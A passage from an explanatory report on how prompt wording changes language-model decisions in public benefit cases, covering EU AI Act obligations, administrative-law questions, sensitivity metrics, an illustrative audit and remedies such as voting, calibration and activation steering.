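### Robustness, and when the AI Act applies

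Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to a rule on wording effects. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their use. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

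A model that changed its decision whenever a caseworker rephrased a question would be hard to reconcile with Article 15. But the article sets no maximum flip rate, and "consistently" refers to the level of performance, not to identical answers. A provider could claim that a model with a steady 95% accuracy performs consistently even if its errors fall on different people each time. Regulators or courts will have to decide how much variation is acceptable.

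The office may bear this duty itself. Most of these obligations fall on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed. But under Article 25, someone who gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose can become its provider. An office that writes a prompt to make an ordinary chatbot assess benefits claims could therefore count as a provider.

These rules have not yet taken effect for benefit systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment replaced the original start date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems.

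| Provision | Subject | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 15, for uses listed in Annex III | Logs, accuracy and robustness | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 12 and 15, for AI in certain regulated products | Logs, accuracy and robustness | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Explanations of individual decisions | 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect before December 2027 |

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025) gave Article 86's starting date as 2 August 2026, but it was published before the amendment.

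The date on which Article 86's right to an explanation takes effect probably hasn't changed, but the right may have little effect for now. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus kept the general application date except for provisions with their own dates. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, states that the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and that Article 86 is in a different chapter. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them is in Section 1, so an office could argue that no benefits system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that legislators would have postponed Article 86 explicitly if they had wanted to. Until a court settles this, the GDPR is a safer basis for demanding an explanation, if the decision counts as automated.

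Canada's 2023 directive requires departments to test for unintended biases and "other factors that may unfairly impact the outcomes" before they launch a system. Prompt wording could easily be such a factor, although the directive doesn't mention it. Departments must also update their published impact assessment when a system's functionality changes. The directive doesn't specify whether a new prompt or model version counts as such a change, although either could alter decisions.

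### When a standing prompt works as an unpublished rule

An office's standing instructions may include both "Answer in two sentences" and "A hospital stay of less than two weeks is not good cause". The second instruction would decide Ms Lind's case before anyone read her file. Lawyers would recognise it as a rule if a ministry put it in a circular.

US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it. Talbert argues that this requirement should sometimes apply to software, because courts consider whether a measure is binding in practice. He points to a risk assessment tool used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains people for deportation. Without formal rulemaking, the agency removed the tool's option to recommend release, and one study estimated that this cut releases by half.

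Talbert would limit the duty to systems that officials must use for decisions affecting legally protected interests. The duty would apply only if the system's design also restricts the lawful ways of reasoning about a case and shapes the record that courts review. The two-week instruction could meet this test if caseworkers had to use the model and the model drafted their reasons.

Talbert's argument faces good objections, however. The detention tool removed an option completely. It is harder to show that a prompt is binding in practice, because a model may not follow its instructions and a caseworker can overrule the model. The Administrative Procedure Act also doesn't require public comment for procedural rules or matters relating to benefits, although other laws can restore the requirement. Talbert is arguing for extending existing law, and he cites no ruling that treats a prompt as a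 rule.

He would exempt minor changes that don't alter the available reasoning or materially affect the pattern of outcomes, but this exception would be difficult to apply to language models. An engineer can often identify such changes in ordinary software by reading the code. A new heading or synonym in a prompt may look trivial and still change decisions, so the office would have to run both versions on a set of files before it could claim the exception. The instruction "Be alert to unjustified claims" is a harder case because it might raise refusals across the whole caseload without containing any condition that anyone could contest.

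In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the government had acted unlawfully by applying an unpublished detention policy that conflicted with its published one. An unpublished prompt that excluded short hospital stays could be unlawful for the same reason if the office had told applicants in its public guidance that it considers every illness individually.

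Canada's directive may not require departments to publish the prompt. They must release custom source code that the government owns, with some exceptions, but the 2023 version defines source code as a program in a human-readable programming language. A prompt written in ordinary English or French probably doesn't qualify, even if it affects the decision more than any of the code.

### Does a changed output make the decision unlawful?

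The argument from equal treatment has two premises: officials must treat like cases alike, and irrelevant wording changes a model's output. Both are largely true, but they are not enough to show that an official who relies on that output acts unlawfully.

Evidence about how a model generally behaves doesn't establish what happened in one case. With a flip rate of 12%, 88 of 100 applicants would have received the same answer under either wording. Ms Lind would have to show that she was among the other 12, or that the office was at fault for using the model without checking it. The experiments with explicit rules suggest that a flip would be unlikely if her claim depended on a firm numerical limit.

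A caseworker may also decide independently of the model, by forming her own view before she sees its answer or by rejecting the answer after reading the file. Her decision could then be lawful even if the model would have given contradictory answers. This defence depends on what she did, and a requirement to click "approve" doesn't prove that she made an independent judgement. Canada's 2023 directive requires a final human decision only for systems with high or very high impacts.

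A more fundamental reply is that the law seldom requires identical results. Two careful officials could disagree about whether 11 days in hospital explain a 98-day delay, and a court might accept either decision. If both are lawful, the final decision isn't wrong just because the model switched from one to the other.

But discretion doesn't permit officials to choose on any basis they like. The Virginia judge who tossed a coin could not have justified his decision by showing that both parents had a reasonable case. Officials have discretion so that they can weigh relevant facts, and the phrasing of the caseworker's question is not one of them. If the law allows only one outcome, Ms Lind doesn't need the equal-treatment argument, because she can challenge a wrong refusal directly.

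The fact that the output can change therefore doesn't by itself show that this decision is unlawful. The argument is more convincing if the caseworker adopted the refusal without assessing the file, an equivalent prompt reverses it, and the office can't offer an independent reason for refusing. In that case, nothing relevant explains why Ms Lind was refused. A UK court could find the decision irrational, and a US court could find no rational connection between the facts and the result. It would hardly matter whether the reversal came from wording or from run-to-run variation, since neither is a reason to refuse someone. None of the rulings described here decided such a case, so this is a prediction about how courts would apply established principles.

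An applicant would find it difficult to prove this because the office controls the prompt, the settings and access to the model. The Austrian court in the Dun & Bradstreet case faced a similar problem. Its expert wanted the company to disclose scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after the woman's assessment, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate. The Court of Justice did not give her a general right to such scores, and left it to the authority or court to examine other people's data. In Ms Lind's case, the reviewing body might likewise have to obtain the prompt and rerun the file itself.

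## How to measure wording effects before deployment

An office can test for wording effects before anyone's benefit depends on the model's answer. It runs the same files through several equivalent prompts and counts the changes in the model's answers. Researchers have proposed several ways of counting, and a small example shows how they differ.

### Four files and four wordings

Suppose an office tests four invented late applications. One applicant spent the whole delay in intensive care, and another applied late because the office had given her the wrong deadline. Both had good cause. A third was on a long cruise without internet access and a fourth forgot, so neither did. The model answers "backdate" (B) or "refuse" (R) to each of these questions:

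1. "Did the applicant have good cause for applying late?"
2. "Was there good cause for the late application?"
3. "Is there good cause for the applicant's delay?"
4. "Did anything stop the applicant from applying sooner?"

| File | Right answer | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | B | B | B | B | B |
| Wrong deadline | B | B | B | B | R |
| Cruise | R | R | R | R | B |
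| Forgot | R | R | R | R | R |

Between wordings 1 and 4, two of the four decisions change, so the flip rate is 50%, although each wording grants two applications.

Errica and colleagues measure sensitivity across any number of wordings. If *p*(*c*) is the average probability of answer *c* across the wordings, and *C* is the number of possible answers, then for one file

sensitivity = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*) / ln *C*

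When the model always gives the same answer to a given wording, *p*(*c*) is the share of wordings that produce answer *c*. Sensitivity is 0 if all the wordings produce the same answer and 1 if they split evenly. A three-to-one split scores 0.81, so the average for the four files is 0.41.

Unlike sensitivity, their second measure, consistency, requires right answers, because it compares two files that should have the same one. If *p* and *q* are the answer shares for the two files,

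consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*(*c*) − *q*(*c*)|

The model answers "backdate" under 100% of the wordings for the intensive-care file and 75% for the wrong-deadline file, so their consistency is 0.75. If sensitivity and consistency are both high, a rewording tends to cause the same mistake in every file of that kind, and a better prompt may fix it. Low consistency suggests the model itself may be the problem.

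The best-to-worst spread is the accuracy of the best wording minus that of the worst, here 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured this spread on six sets of multiple-choice questions, which they altered with typing errors, paraphrases and other small changes. The average spread was 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 for GPT-5 and 12.7 for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Testing more wordings can widen the spread but never narrow it, so two models should be compared only on the same wordings.

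Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, borrow a measure from research in which several people label the same texts. Their prompt stability score treats each wording as if it were a human coder and calculates Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement. In the table, 6 of the 24 pairs of answers to the same file differ, or 25%. *D*ₑ is the disagreement we would expect if all 16 answers were shuffled among the files. Here it is 53%. Alpha is therefore 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Barrie and colleagues calculate a separate score for repeated runs of one prompt.

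These scores can mislead when one answer dominates. A model that refuses everyone has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1. Alpha can look alarming even when few decisions change. If two wordings both refuse the same 98 of 100 applicants, and each grants a different one of the remaining two, the flip rate is only 2%. Alpha is about zero, however, because the wordings never agree on whom to grant, so an office should look at both the flip rate and alpha.

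### One bad paraphrase

Every change in the table comes from wording 4, which asks a different question from the other wordings. Nothing stopped the second applicant from applying sooner, but she had good cause because the office misinformed her. The cruise did stop the third applicant, but a cruise isn't good cause. The model answered wording 4 correctly all four times. Without that wording, sensitivity and spread fall to 0, and consistency and alpha rise to 1.

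In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gave models a multiple-choice test using five prompts. One prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until the length limit cut them off. He excluded that prompt, and wording then accounted for 2.7% of the variance in his estimate of the models' accuracy. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off replies as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70%.

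An office's own staff can write equivalent prompts, which takes time but produces the phrasing that caseworkers use. A language model can produce many versions cheaply, but they may be too tidy. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered the accuracy of the open models by at most 1.2 points, while typing errors and other changes to individual words lowered it by 7 to 9 points. They suggest that a model's paraphrase may standardise the language and so make the question easier. GPT-5, however, lost 5.7 points on the paraphrases.

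The remaining method is back-translation, which Kunievsky and Evans (2025) used in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*. GPT-4o-mini translated each question through two other languages, at least one of them Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, and back into English. From the 500 versions this produced, the researchers kept the 50 that differed most from one another. GPT-4o-mini also checked whether each version still meant the same thing, so it could have missed its own mistranslations.

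People should therefore do the final check. Romanou and colleagues count a change as harmless if the right answer stays the same and no necessary information disappears. In an office, two officials who know the regulation could separately list the conditions each version asks about, and reject any version whose lists differ from those for the original. Wording 4 would fail because it never mentions good cause. The officials should do this before seeing the model's answers, because they may be tempted to fault only the wordings that cause trouble. Barrie and colleagues favour automatic paraphrasing for a similar reason, since it leaves researchers less freedom to select prompts that perform well.

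### Dividing the variation among its causes

Kunievsky and Evans separate the effects of wording and chance by dividing the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Applied to benefit files, with *v* for the answer, *I* for the file, *p* for the wording and E for an average, their equation is:

Var(*v*) = Var(E[*v*|*I*]) + E[Var(E[*v*|*p*]|*I*)] + E[Var(*v*|*p*)]

The terms on the right are the variance between files, between wordings of the same file, and between repeated runs of the same wording.

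Suppose the model backdates a particular file in 90% of runs under one wording and 50% under another. If "backdate" counts as 1 and "refuse" as 0, the average answer is 0.7 and the variance for that file is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each wording's average lies 0.2 from the overall average, so wording contributes 0.2² = 0.04 of the variance. The remaining 0.17 comes from variation between runs of the same wording. Wording therefore accounts for only 19% of the file's variance, even though it changes the chance of backdating by 40 percentage points. An office that reported only the 19% would make a serious problem look minor.

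Kunievsky and Evans tested five open models on 15 everyday questions with numerical answers, such as how many trucks someone needs to move a given number of boxes. For each question, they used three quantities, 50 wordings and 50 runs per wording. In the truck question, wording explained only about 0.4% of the variance for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but the number of boxes hardly affected its answers either. The 70-billion-parameter model responded clearly to the number of boxes and was somewhat more sensitive to wording than the smaller model. An audit therefore also needs a positive control like the one in the mortgage experiment.

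The equation has no term for the choice of model, because Kunievsky and Evans analysed each model separately. Messing includes such a term. When three models judged whether chatbot replies were safe, differences in how strict they were overall made up 43.8% of the variance in the average rating. Disagreements about particular replies added 16.7%. Wording had almost no effect common to all three judges, but wording effects that differed between judges added 12.4%.

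Such percentages depend heavily on what researchers measure. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, to changes in the prompt. Messing's 2.7% comes from the same set. Different models and prompts explain part of the gap, but the two studies also analyse different kinds of variance. Messing breaks down the uncertainty in an average over 200 questions and many runs, in which most random variation cancels out. Romanou and colleagues analyse whether single answers are right. They ran each prompt only once, so their figure includes run-to-run variation, as they acknowledge. Ms Lind receives one decision rather than an average, so the variance of single answers matters more to her.

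The effect of wording also depends on what is measured. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' answers, but only 4% in the number of ideas. Repeated runs explained 11% of the variance in originality and 34% in the number of ideas. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and differences between the texts explained only 34.4% of the variance in scores. Another 33.4% arose because some models gave systematically higher scores than others, which an office could correct for. Much of the remaining 32.2% presumably came from models disagreeing about particular texts, which no general correction would remove.

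### The "Prompt Lottery" study

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few large tests of prompt wording with baselines for both repeated runs and people. Five models graded texts from 12 datasets, for example by deciding whether a chatbot's reply was understandable or scoring an answer's correctness from 1 to 5. Each task used an original prompt and four paraphrases, giving 825 combinations of task, model and wording.

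The study reports agreement mainly as Fleiss' kappa, which is close to Krippendorff's alpha and has a similar scale. Agreement was 0.89 across five identical runs at a temperature of almost zero, and 0.80 among ten human annotators working from the different wordings. When the models received the different wordings, agreement fell to 0.24 according to the text, although the average in the detailed results is 0.40. The study doesn't explain this discrepancy, but either figure is far below both baselines.

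Agreement varied widely around the average. It was 0.90 when the Kimi model judged whether answers were supported by evidence, and 0.15 when GPT-oss judged whether replies were interesting. Wording could also change which system ranked first. In a test of factual answers, the ranking of four systems changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts, while in one dialogue test the ranking never changed.

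Some of the paraphrases may have changed the task. In the published example, one prompt has the model judge whether a reply is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy reply can be understandable without being clear. Annotators rated the prompts' equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, which is good but leaves room for such differences. On yes-or-no tasks, all five wordings apparently produced the same answer in only 32% of cases, yet the original prompt's answer matched the majority in 94.7%. If both figures are right, most of the disagreement came from the paraphrases, as would happen if one or two of them were poor.

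People read the same wordings and mostly gave the same grades, which is evidence that the paraphrases don't explain all of the variation in the models' results. But people can guess from the examples what an evaluator wants, and Subasic and colleagues don't explain how they rescaled the human scores to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison with the models may not be exact.

When they raised the temperature to 0.7, repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at only 0.39, about as poorly as different wordings did at a temperature of almost zero. An office that tested new wordings at 0.7 without also repeating the original prompt could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the wording.

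### An audit of 300 closed files

An office could draw 300 files at random from last year's completed cases before it uses a model for requests like Ms Lind's. Staff would remove the old decision and any notes that reveal it, so that the model can't copy the outcome. They would then prepare five wordings of the office's question and three versions of each applicant's account: the original letter, a plain summary and a more vivid retelling. All three must contain the same facts.

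Running every file under all 15 combinations takes 4,500 runs. Running each file four more times with the current prompt and the original letter adds 1,200, and running one version of each file with a decisive fact changed adds 300, for a total of 6,000. Computing costs shouldn't be an obstacle, since Barrie and colleagues estimate that labelling about 3.1 million short texts with GPT-3.5 cost 158 dollars. Newer models and long files cost more, but staff time to check the rewritten letters would probably be the largest expense.

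The following results are invented. Each row changes one thing and compares the decisions with the first run of the current prompt.

| What changed | Files with a different decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (average of the repeated runs) | 6 (2%) |
| Office wording B | 9 (3%) |
| Office wording C | 8 (3%) |
| Office wording D | 7 (2%) |
| Office wording E | 27 (9%) |
| Plain telling | 8 (3%) |
| Vivid telling | 21 (7%) |
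| A decisive fact | 276 (92%) |

Wordings B, C and D cause hardly more changes than chance. Wording E changes 27 decisions, about 21 more than the baseline, so it probably affects around 7% of files. The vivid telling is harder to deal with, because the office can drop wording E but can't tell applicants how to write. The last row shows that the model usually responds to decisive facts, but staff should read the 24 files where it didn't.

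The other combinations show whether the effects depend on each other. For example, a vivid letter might change the decision only when the question invites sympathy, and testing one change at a time would miss this.

### If no file changes

Suppose instead that none of the 300 decisions changed between two prompts. The true flip rate, *r*, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no flips in 300 independent files is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is about 1%. For an agency making 100,000 decisions a year, the audit can't rule out that the result depends on the wording for up to about 1,000 people.

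Dividing three by the number of files gives a quick approximation of this bound. To lower it to 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 files. Running the same 300 files more often doesn't help, because the bound depends on how many different files the office has tested. The bound applies only to the prompts in the test and to files like those in the sample.

### What the average hides

In the invented audit, the four alternative wordings change an average of 4% of decisions, but the worst, wording E, changes 9%. If caseworkers can use any of them, some applicants will get the worst one, so the office should report both figures. The highest of several results is partly due to chance, so a second sample of files would show whether wording E really changes that many decisions.

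The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose 24 of the 27 changes were from "backdate" to "refuse". If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 20,000 audits, so wording E almost certainly makes the model stricter.

Changes also tend to cluster in close cases. In Messing's safety test, 94% of the replies were rated safe, and the variance was concentrated in the borderline 6%. Before the audit, experienced caseworkers could mark the files they consider close to the legal threshold. If they marked 40, and the decision changed in 18 of those under wording E, the flip rate would be 45% for close cases and 3.5% for the other 260. An office with few close cases in its sample should add more and report the added cases separately, because including them would distort the overall rate.

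The same applies to groups of applicants. Suppose 60 of the letters came from people writing in a second language, and 12 of their decisions changed, compared with 15 of the other 240. The rates would be 20% and 6%, but the overall rate of 9% would conceal the difference. Kunievsky and Evans warn that sensitivity to phrasing can disadvantage people by dialect or education. Small groups need larger samples, because even if none of the 60 decisions had changed, the upper bound on that group's rate would be about 5%.

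Reading the individual files can also reveal what is wrong. Errica and colleagues found that the ten questions on which Llama 3 was most sensitive to wording in a classification task were all about dates. The prompt hadn't specified that dates belonged in the "number" category. Adding one sentence saying so raised the correct answers to those ten questions from 152 to 259 out of 300. Similarly, a cluster of benefit files whose decisions change with the wording might show that the guidance leaves unclear whether a short hospital stay counts as good cause.

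### How much change is acceptable, and for how long

None of these measures has a pass mark for public decisions, so an office must decide how much variation to tolerate. Barrie and colleagues decline to set a general threshold. They suggest investigating any prompt that scores below 0.8, a common convention for human coders, but that score doesn't show how many people would get a different decision. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets no limit either. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published statistical methods for evaluating AI, which help an office measure the problem. Messing describes them as separating variation between test questions from variation within them.

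Before seeing the test results, the agency should set a limit on how often rewording the prompt may change the model's answer. The limit should be stricter where a changed answer could stop someone's rent money and lose them their flat than where it would send the file to a caseworker and take up time. The rate at which existing caseworkers disagree on the same files would be a useful comparison.

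A model can pass a wording test and still give wrong answers. Comparing its answers with the original decisions wouldn't settle whether its answers are correct, because some of those decisions may have been mistakes. To measure accuracy, officials would need to decide a sample of the files again without seeing the model's answers.

The result also applies only to the system that the office tested. In one three-way classification task, Errica and colleagues measured an average sensitivity of 0.02 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Mixtral with the same simple type of prompt, so a good result could stop being valid when the office changes models. Adding a sentence to the standing instructions could have the same effect. The caseload can change even if the office changes nothing, for example when a factory closes and hundreds of people with unfamiliar reasons for delay apply at once. The office could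 keep the 300 files and run them again after every change to the model or prompt, but a change in the caseload requires new files.

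## Methods that reduce wording effects, and how well they work

An office that finds wording effects in its audit can keep its own wording constant, combine the answers to several wordings, change the prompt or the model, or stop using the model to make the final decision. These remedies address different sources of variation, and some can make the problem worse.

### Freezing the system

Freezing means approving one prompt and using it for every file. The office also fixes the model version and the temperature, and uses batch-invariant routines so that other requests on the server can't affect the answer. For each decision it keeps the complete prompt, including the file as the model received it, together with the model version, the settings, the software and the output. A reviewer can then rerun Ms Lind's file and should get the same answer.

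A low temperature alone doesn't achieve this. Full control is realistic mainly for an office that runs an open model on its own computers. An office that rents a model depends on the supplier for the routines and loses its model version when the supplier shuts it down.

Freezing the prompt also preserves whichever wording the office happened to choose. If the office in the invented audit had approved wording E, 27 of the 300 decisions would have differed, on every rerun, from those under the current prompt. All applicants would at least be assessed with the same prompt, which is better than letting caseworkers improvise.

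Picking the most accurate wording makes the choice only slightly less arbitrary. Subasic and colleagues compared model outputs from five wordings with human ratings on three datasets. The original wording ranked third or fourth, but the best wording's correlation with the human ratings was at most 0.02 higher than the original's, and no wording ranked first on all three datasets. Two wordings can also be about equally accurate overall but produce different results for individual people, and the office then can't use accuracy to choose between them.

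Freezing a system does not make applicants' letters less varied, and the system may give different answers to a vivid letter and a terse one every time.

### Voting across paraphrases

Instead of trusting one wording, the office can put each file to the model in five equivalent wordings and take the majority answer. Suppose each wording produces the model's usual answer to a file 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five do so is

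10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five runs give the usual answer. Two separate panels agree if both give the usual answer or neither does, which happens 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 89% of the time. Two single runs would agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

The gain shrinks when the wordings tend to give the unusual answer at the same time. Suppose a model first summarises Ms Lind's letter, each panel works from a fresh summary, and one summary in ten omits the hospital stay. When the stay is omitted, all five wordings give the unusual answer. When it is included, each wording gives the usual answer eight times out of nine, so the average for a single wording is still 80%. A panel reaches the usual answer about 89% of the time instead of 94%, and two panels agree about 80% of the time instead of 89%. If all five wordings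 always gave the same answer as each other, the panel would be no better than a single run.

Voting also makes the usual answer more likely to be chosen when that answer is wrong. If each of five wordings gives the right answer 40% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

The best evidence for majority voting concerns prompt format. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on 52 tasks and eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, varying only formatting features such as capital letters, separators and option labels. They also tested majority voting with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks. Without voting, the average gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 3.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek, although it reached 8 to 10 on some tasks.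 Voting reduced the averages to 1.8 and 2.8 and narrowed the gap in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, with little change in accuracy.

The benefit of using several formats depends on how the office combines the answers. On the eight open models, Seleznyov and colleagues averaged the probabilities from different formats instead of counting votes. This narrowed the gap on four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could skew the average, whereas in a vote it counts only once.

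The results are less clear for paraphrases. Subasic and colleagues measured how closely judgements combined across several wordings matched human ratings. With the original prompt, the correlations on three datasets were 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49. They rose to 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55 when the researchers accepted an answer only if more than half of the wordings produced it. But this comparison excluded cases without such a majority, which are probably the hardest. When the researchers kept those cases and used the average score instead, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, so two of the three gains were small.

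An office can't discard an applicant, so it would have to send the undecided files to a caseworker, and there could be many of them. On tasks with more than two possible scores, the five wordings produced no majority in 41% of cases. Yes-or-no tasks are more manageable, but voting would have changed few answers there because the original prompt's answer nearly always matched the majority. The researchers didn't test whether asking the same question five times, with some randomness, would have worked as well as paraphrasing it.

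Asking a question in five wordings and taking the majority answer takes five times as much computing as asking once. Subasic and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict when the first answer would match the majority, so that the system could skip the other four. They estimate an average of about two calls per case, but their calculation assumes that every first answer matches. On the graded tasks, only 44% did, so by the same arithmetic those tasks would need about three calls per case. The small model also wrongly skips the vote in about 15% of the cases where it would have mattered, so the saving is not worthwhile when someone's rent depends on the decision.

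### Correcting a lean towards one answer

Some prompts push every file in the same direction, and batch calibration tries to remove that push. In the earlier notation, *d* is a file's score for "approve" minus its score for "deny". The method calculates the average of *d* over a batch of files, written *d̄*, and subtracts it:

*d*′ = *d* − *d̄*

If a rewording lowers *d* by 0.8 for every file, it also lowers *d̄* by 0.8, and the two changes cancel. An effect that varies from file to file doesn't cancel in this way.

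Calibration was the strongest method in the main comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues. It raised average accuracy on all eight open models and narrowed the gap between formats on six, with almost no extra computing. But subtracting the average assumes that approvals and refusals are roughly balanced. When the researchers changed the tasks so that 90% of the examples had the same right answer, calibration did worse than ordinary prompting with two worked examples. A benefits office that rightly grants nine in ten applications would have the same imbalance.

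A worse problem for an office is that a person's benefit would depend on who else applied that week. Suppose Ms Lind's file has a *d* of 0.4. The model approves her request if the batch average is zero, but refuses it in a batch of unusually strong applications with an average of 1.0, because her corrected score is then −0.6. The office could avoid this by calculating the average once, from a fixed set of old files, but the correction would become outdated if the caseload changed.

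How the software obtains the answer also matters. Seleznyov and colleagues compared letting the model write its answer with calculating the probability of each permitted option and choosing the most probable. For Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, the standard deviation across formats was 16 percentage points with written answers and 1.5 with option probabilities. Some of this difference probably comes from the rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues criticised, because the written answers had to match the expected text exactly. An office whose software accepts only exact labels still has a practical reason to prefer option probabilities, though some commercial services don't disclose them.

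### Telling the model to ignore the framing

Adding a sentence to the prompt is the easiest remedy, but Hwang and colleagues report that the obvious sentences backfire. They told three small models to evaluate the FRAGILE cases objectively and, in separate tests, to reason before deciding or to take a third-person perspective. The instruction to be objective raised the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 50.7% on Llama, from 21.9% to 52.3% on Mistral and from 32.3% to 53.1% on Qwen.

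With the instruction, Mistral flipped in 52.9% of cases after value-laden retelling and 48.7% after vivid description. Both rates are suspiciously close to the 50% expected if the two answers were unrelated and the model favoured each option equally often. Without the instruction, the rates were 36.3% and 8.6%, so if framing were causing the flips, vivid description should still have had a much weaker effect. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts also shifted the models' answers to the unframed cases, so at least some of the increase may come from the added instruction rather than greater sensitivity to framing.

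Prompt fixes do not always make framing effects worse, even on these models. In the paper's appendix, a general instruction to rely on one's values lowered the flip rate to 20.8% on Llama, 21.0% on Mistral and 22.0% on Qwen when it was in the system prompt, the part of the prompt reserved for standing instructions. At the beginning or end of the ordinary prompt, the same kind of instruction had little effect on Llama, slightly raised the rate on Mistral and lowered it on Qwen.

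An office couldn't simply copy the successful instruction, because an official should apply the regulation, not a model's values. "Decide only on the conditions in section 12" would be a better candidate. Chun and Elkins's mortgage cases suggest that stating explicit conditions does much to reduce wording effects, since removing the order to ignore the emotional story made no clear difference. The office would have to run both the framed and plain versions of each test file under the new instruction. Comparing framed files under the new prompt with plain files under the old one would mix the effect of the framing with the effect of the prompt.

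### VALIGN

Hwang and colleagues propose an alternative, VALIGN, which changes the calculation inside the model. It works on the hidden state about two-thirds of the way through the network and has a preparation phase and a decision phase.

1. **Find a value direction.** The researchers ask the model which values it uses to make decisions. They record the hidden state at the end of this question, remove variation due to style and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, **w**.
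2. **Find the framing directions.** They subtract the hidden state for each plain case from the hidden state for its framed version, using time framing and vivid description. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds the four directions, **v**₁ to **v**₄, in which these differences vary most.
3. **Add an instruction.** For each new case, a system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to "let your core values guide your judgment".
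4. **Adjust the hidden state.** The software adds a multiple of the value direction, **h*** = **h** + α**w**, and removes whatever lies along the four framing directions:

**h**′ = **h*** − Σ (**h*** · **v**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ

If a hidden state had only two coordinates, (3, 4), and framing changed the first, the removal would leave (0, 4). Two cases that differed only in the first coordinate would become identical at that point in the model's computation. The removal would also erase anything else the first coordinate encoded, including relevant facts.

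| Model | Flip rate before | With the general instruction alone | With VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

The improvement varied widely between models. On Llama, VALIGN cut flips after value-laden retelling from 39.9% to 12.8%, but on Mistral only from 36.3% to 31.5%. On Qwen, the general instruction achieved almost the whole reduction without access to the hidden state. Adding random noise to the hidden state raised the flip rate on all three models, so merely disturbing the calculation doesn't produce VALIGN's benefit.

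The method's parts also depend on each other. Without the removal step, Llama's flip rate under time framing was 45.6%, compared with 30.2% with no remedy. An office that implemented only part of the method could end up with more flipped decisions than before.

Decisions sometimes became less accurate even when they flipped less often. In medical triage, accuracy rose in every reported comparison, by 0.2 to 8.2 percentage points. In conflicts between social roles, Qwen's accuracy rose by up to 16.5 points, but Llama's fell by 4.9 to 14.3 points, depending on the framing, and Mistral's fell by 18.8 points after value-laden retelling. Llama's accuracy under time framing ended at 50.4%, close to chance for a choice between two options. Hwang and colleagues suggest that steering a model towards its own values can conflict with a task that requires it to weigh obligations. Applying a benefits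 regulation is such a task. The court cases would be the closest comparison, but they don't report accuracy for those.

VALIGN requires access to the model's internal calculations, so an office can use it only with an open model. Its framing directions come from only two kinds of framing, and other kinds may move the hidden state in different directions.

### Training on several phrasings

Another approach is to train a model so that the choice between equivalent phrasings matters less. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets of task types the models had not seen in training. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlapped with the expected answer.

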